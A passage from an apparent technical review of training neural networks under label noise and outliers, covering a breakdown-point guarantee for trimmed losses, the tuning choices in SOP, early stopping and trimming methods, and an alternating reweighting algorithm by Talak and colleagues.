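They also prove a breakdown-point guarantee. If the loss keeps h of n examples, then replacing up to n − h of them with arbitrary values cannot make the variation of the fitted function infinite. The proof compares the trained network with any fixed one. The fixed network's total loss on the clean examples is finite, and the trained network's total loss cannot be higher, so the trained network's variation is at most the fixed network's loss divided by λ. This bound is very large when λ is small, and it does not ensure accurate predictions.

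### Choosing the settings

Each of these methods requires some choice that depends on the data. SOP doesn't need the noise rate, because Liu and colleagues kept their settings fixed across noise levels, but they changed the learning-rate ratios with the dataset and the kind of noise. The ratio for u was 10 on CIFAR-10, 1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on the web datasets. The ratio for v was 10 under symmetric noise on both CIFAR datasets and 100 under asymmetric noise. Someone with a new dataset would not know which kind of noise it contains. SOP+ also needs the proportions of the true classes for one of its penalties.

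Li and colleagues give a formula for when to stop training early, but it depends on the cluster centres, which are unknown in practice. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that choosing the stopping time would require validation data. Held-out data with noisy labels are reliable for this choice under symmetric noise, but not always under class-dependent noise. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) addresses the case where no validation data are available.

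The trimmed loss requires choosing what share of examples to drop. Okuno and Yagishita dropped 10% when 3 or 5% were outliers, and their guarantee no longer holds if the share of outliers is larger than the share dropped. Werner's interpolation of a clean subset depends on a similar choice. The other settings can be chosen without clean validation data. Okuno and Yagishita scored each setting by its trimmed loss on a held-out 20% of the contaminated data. Across settings, this score had a correlation of 0.86 with the error on clean test data.

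Talak and colleagues try to eliminate the tuning. Their algorithm alternates between training on a weighted loss and updating the weights, which it treats as the probabilities that examples are clean. It also adjusts the cut-off of the robust loss during training. They used it to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs in which up to 80% of the pixels were corrupted. A truncated loss, like Tukey's biweight, protects the model only if the weights identify the outliers before the model fits them.
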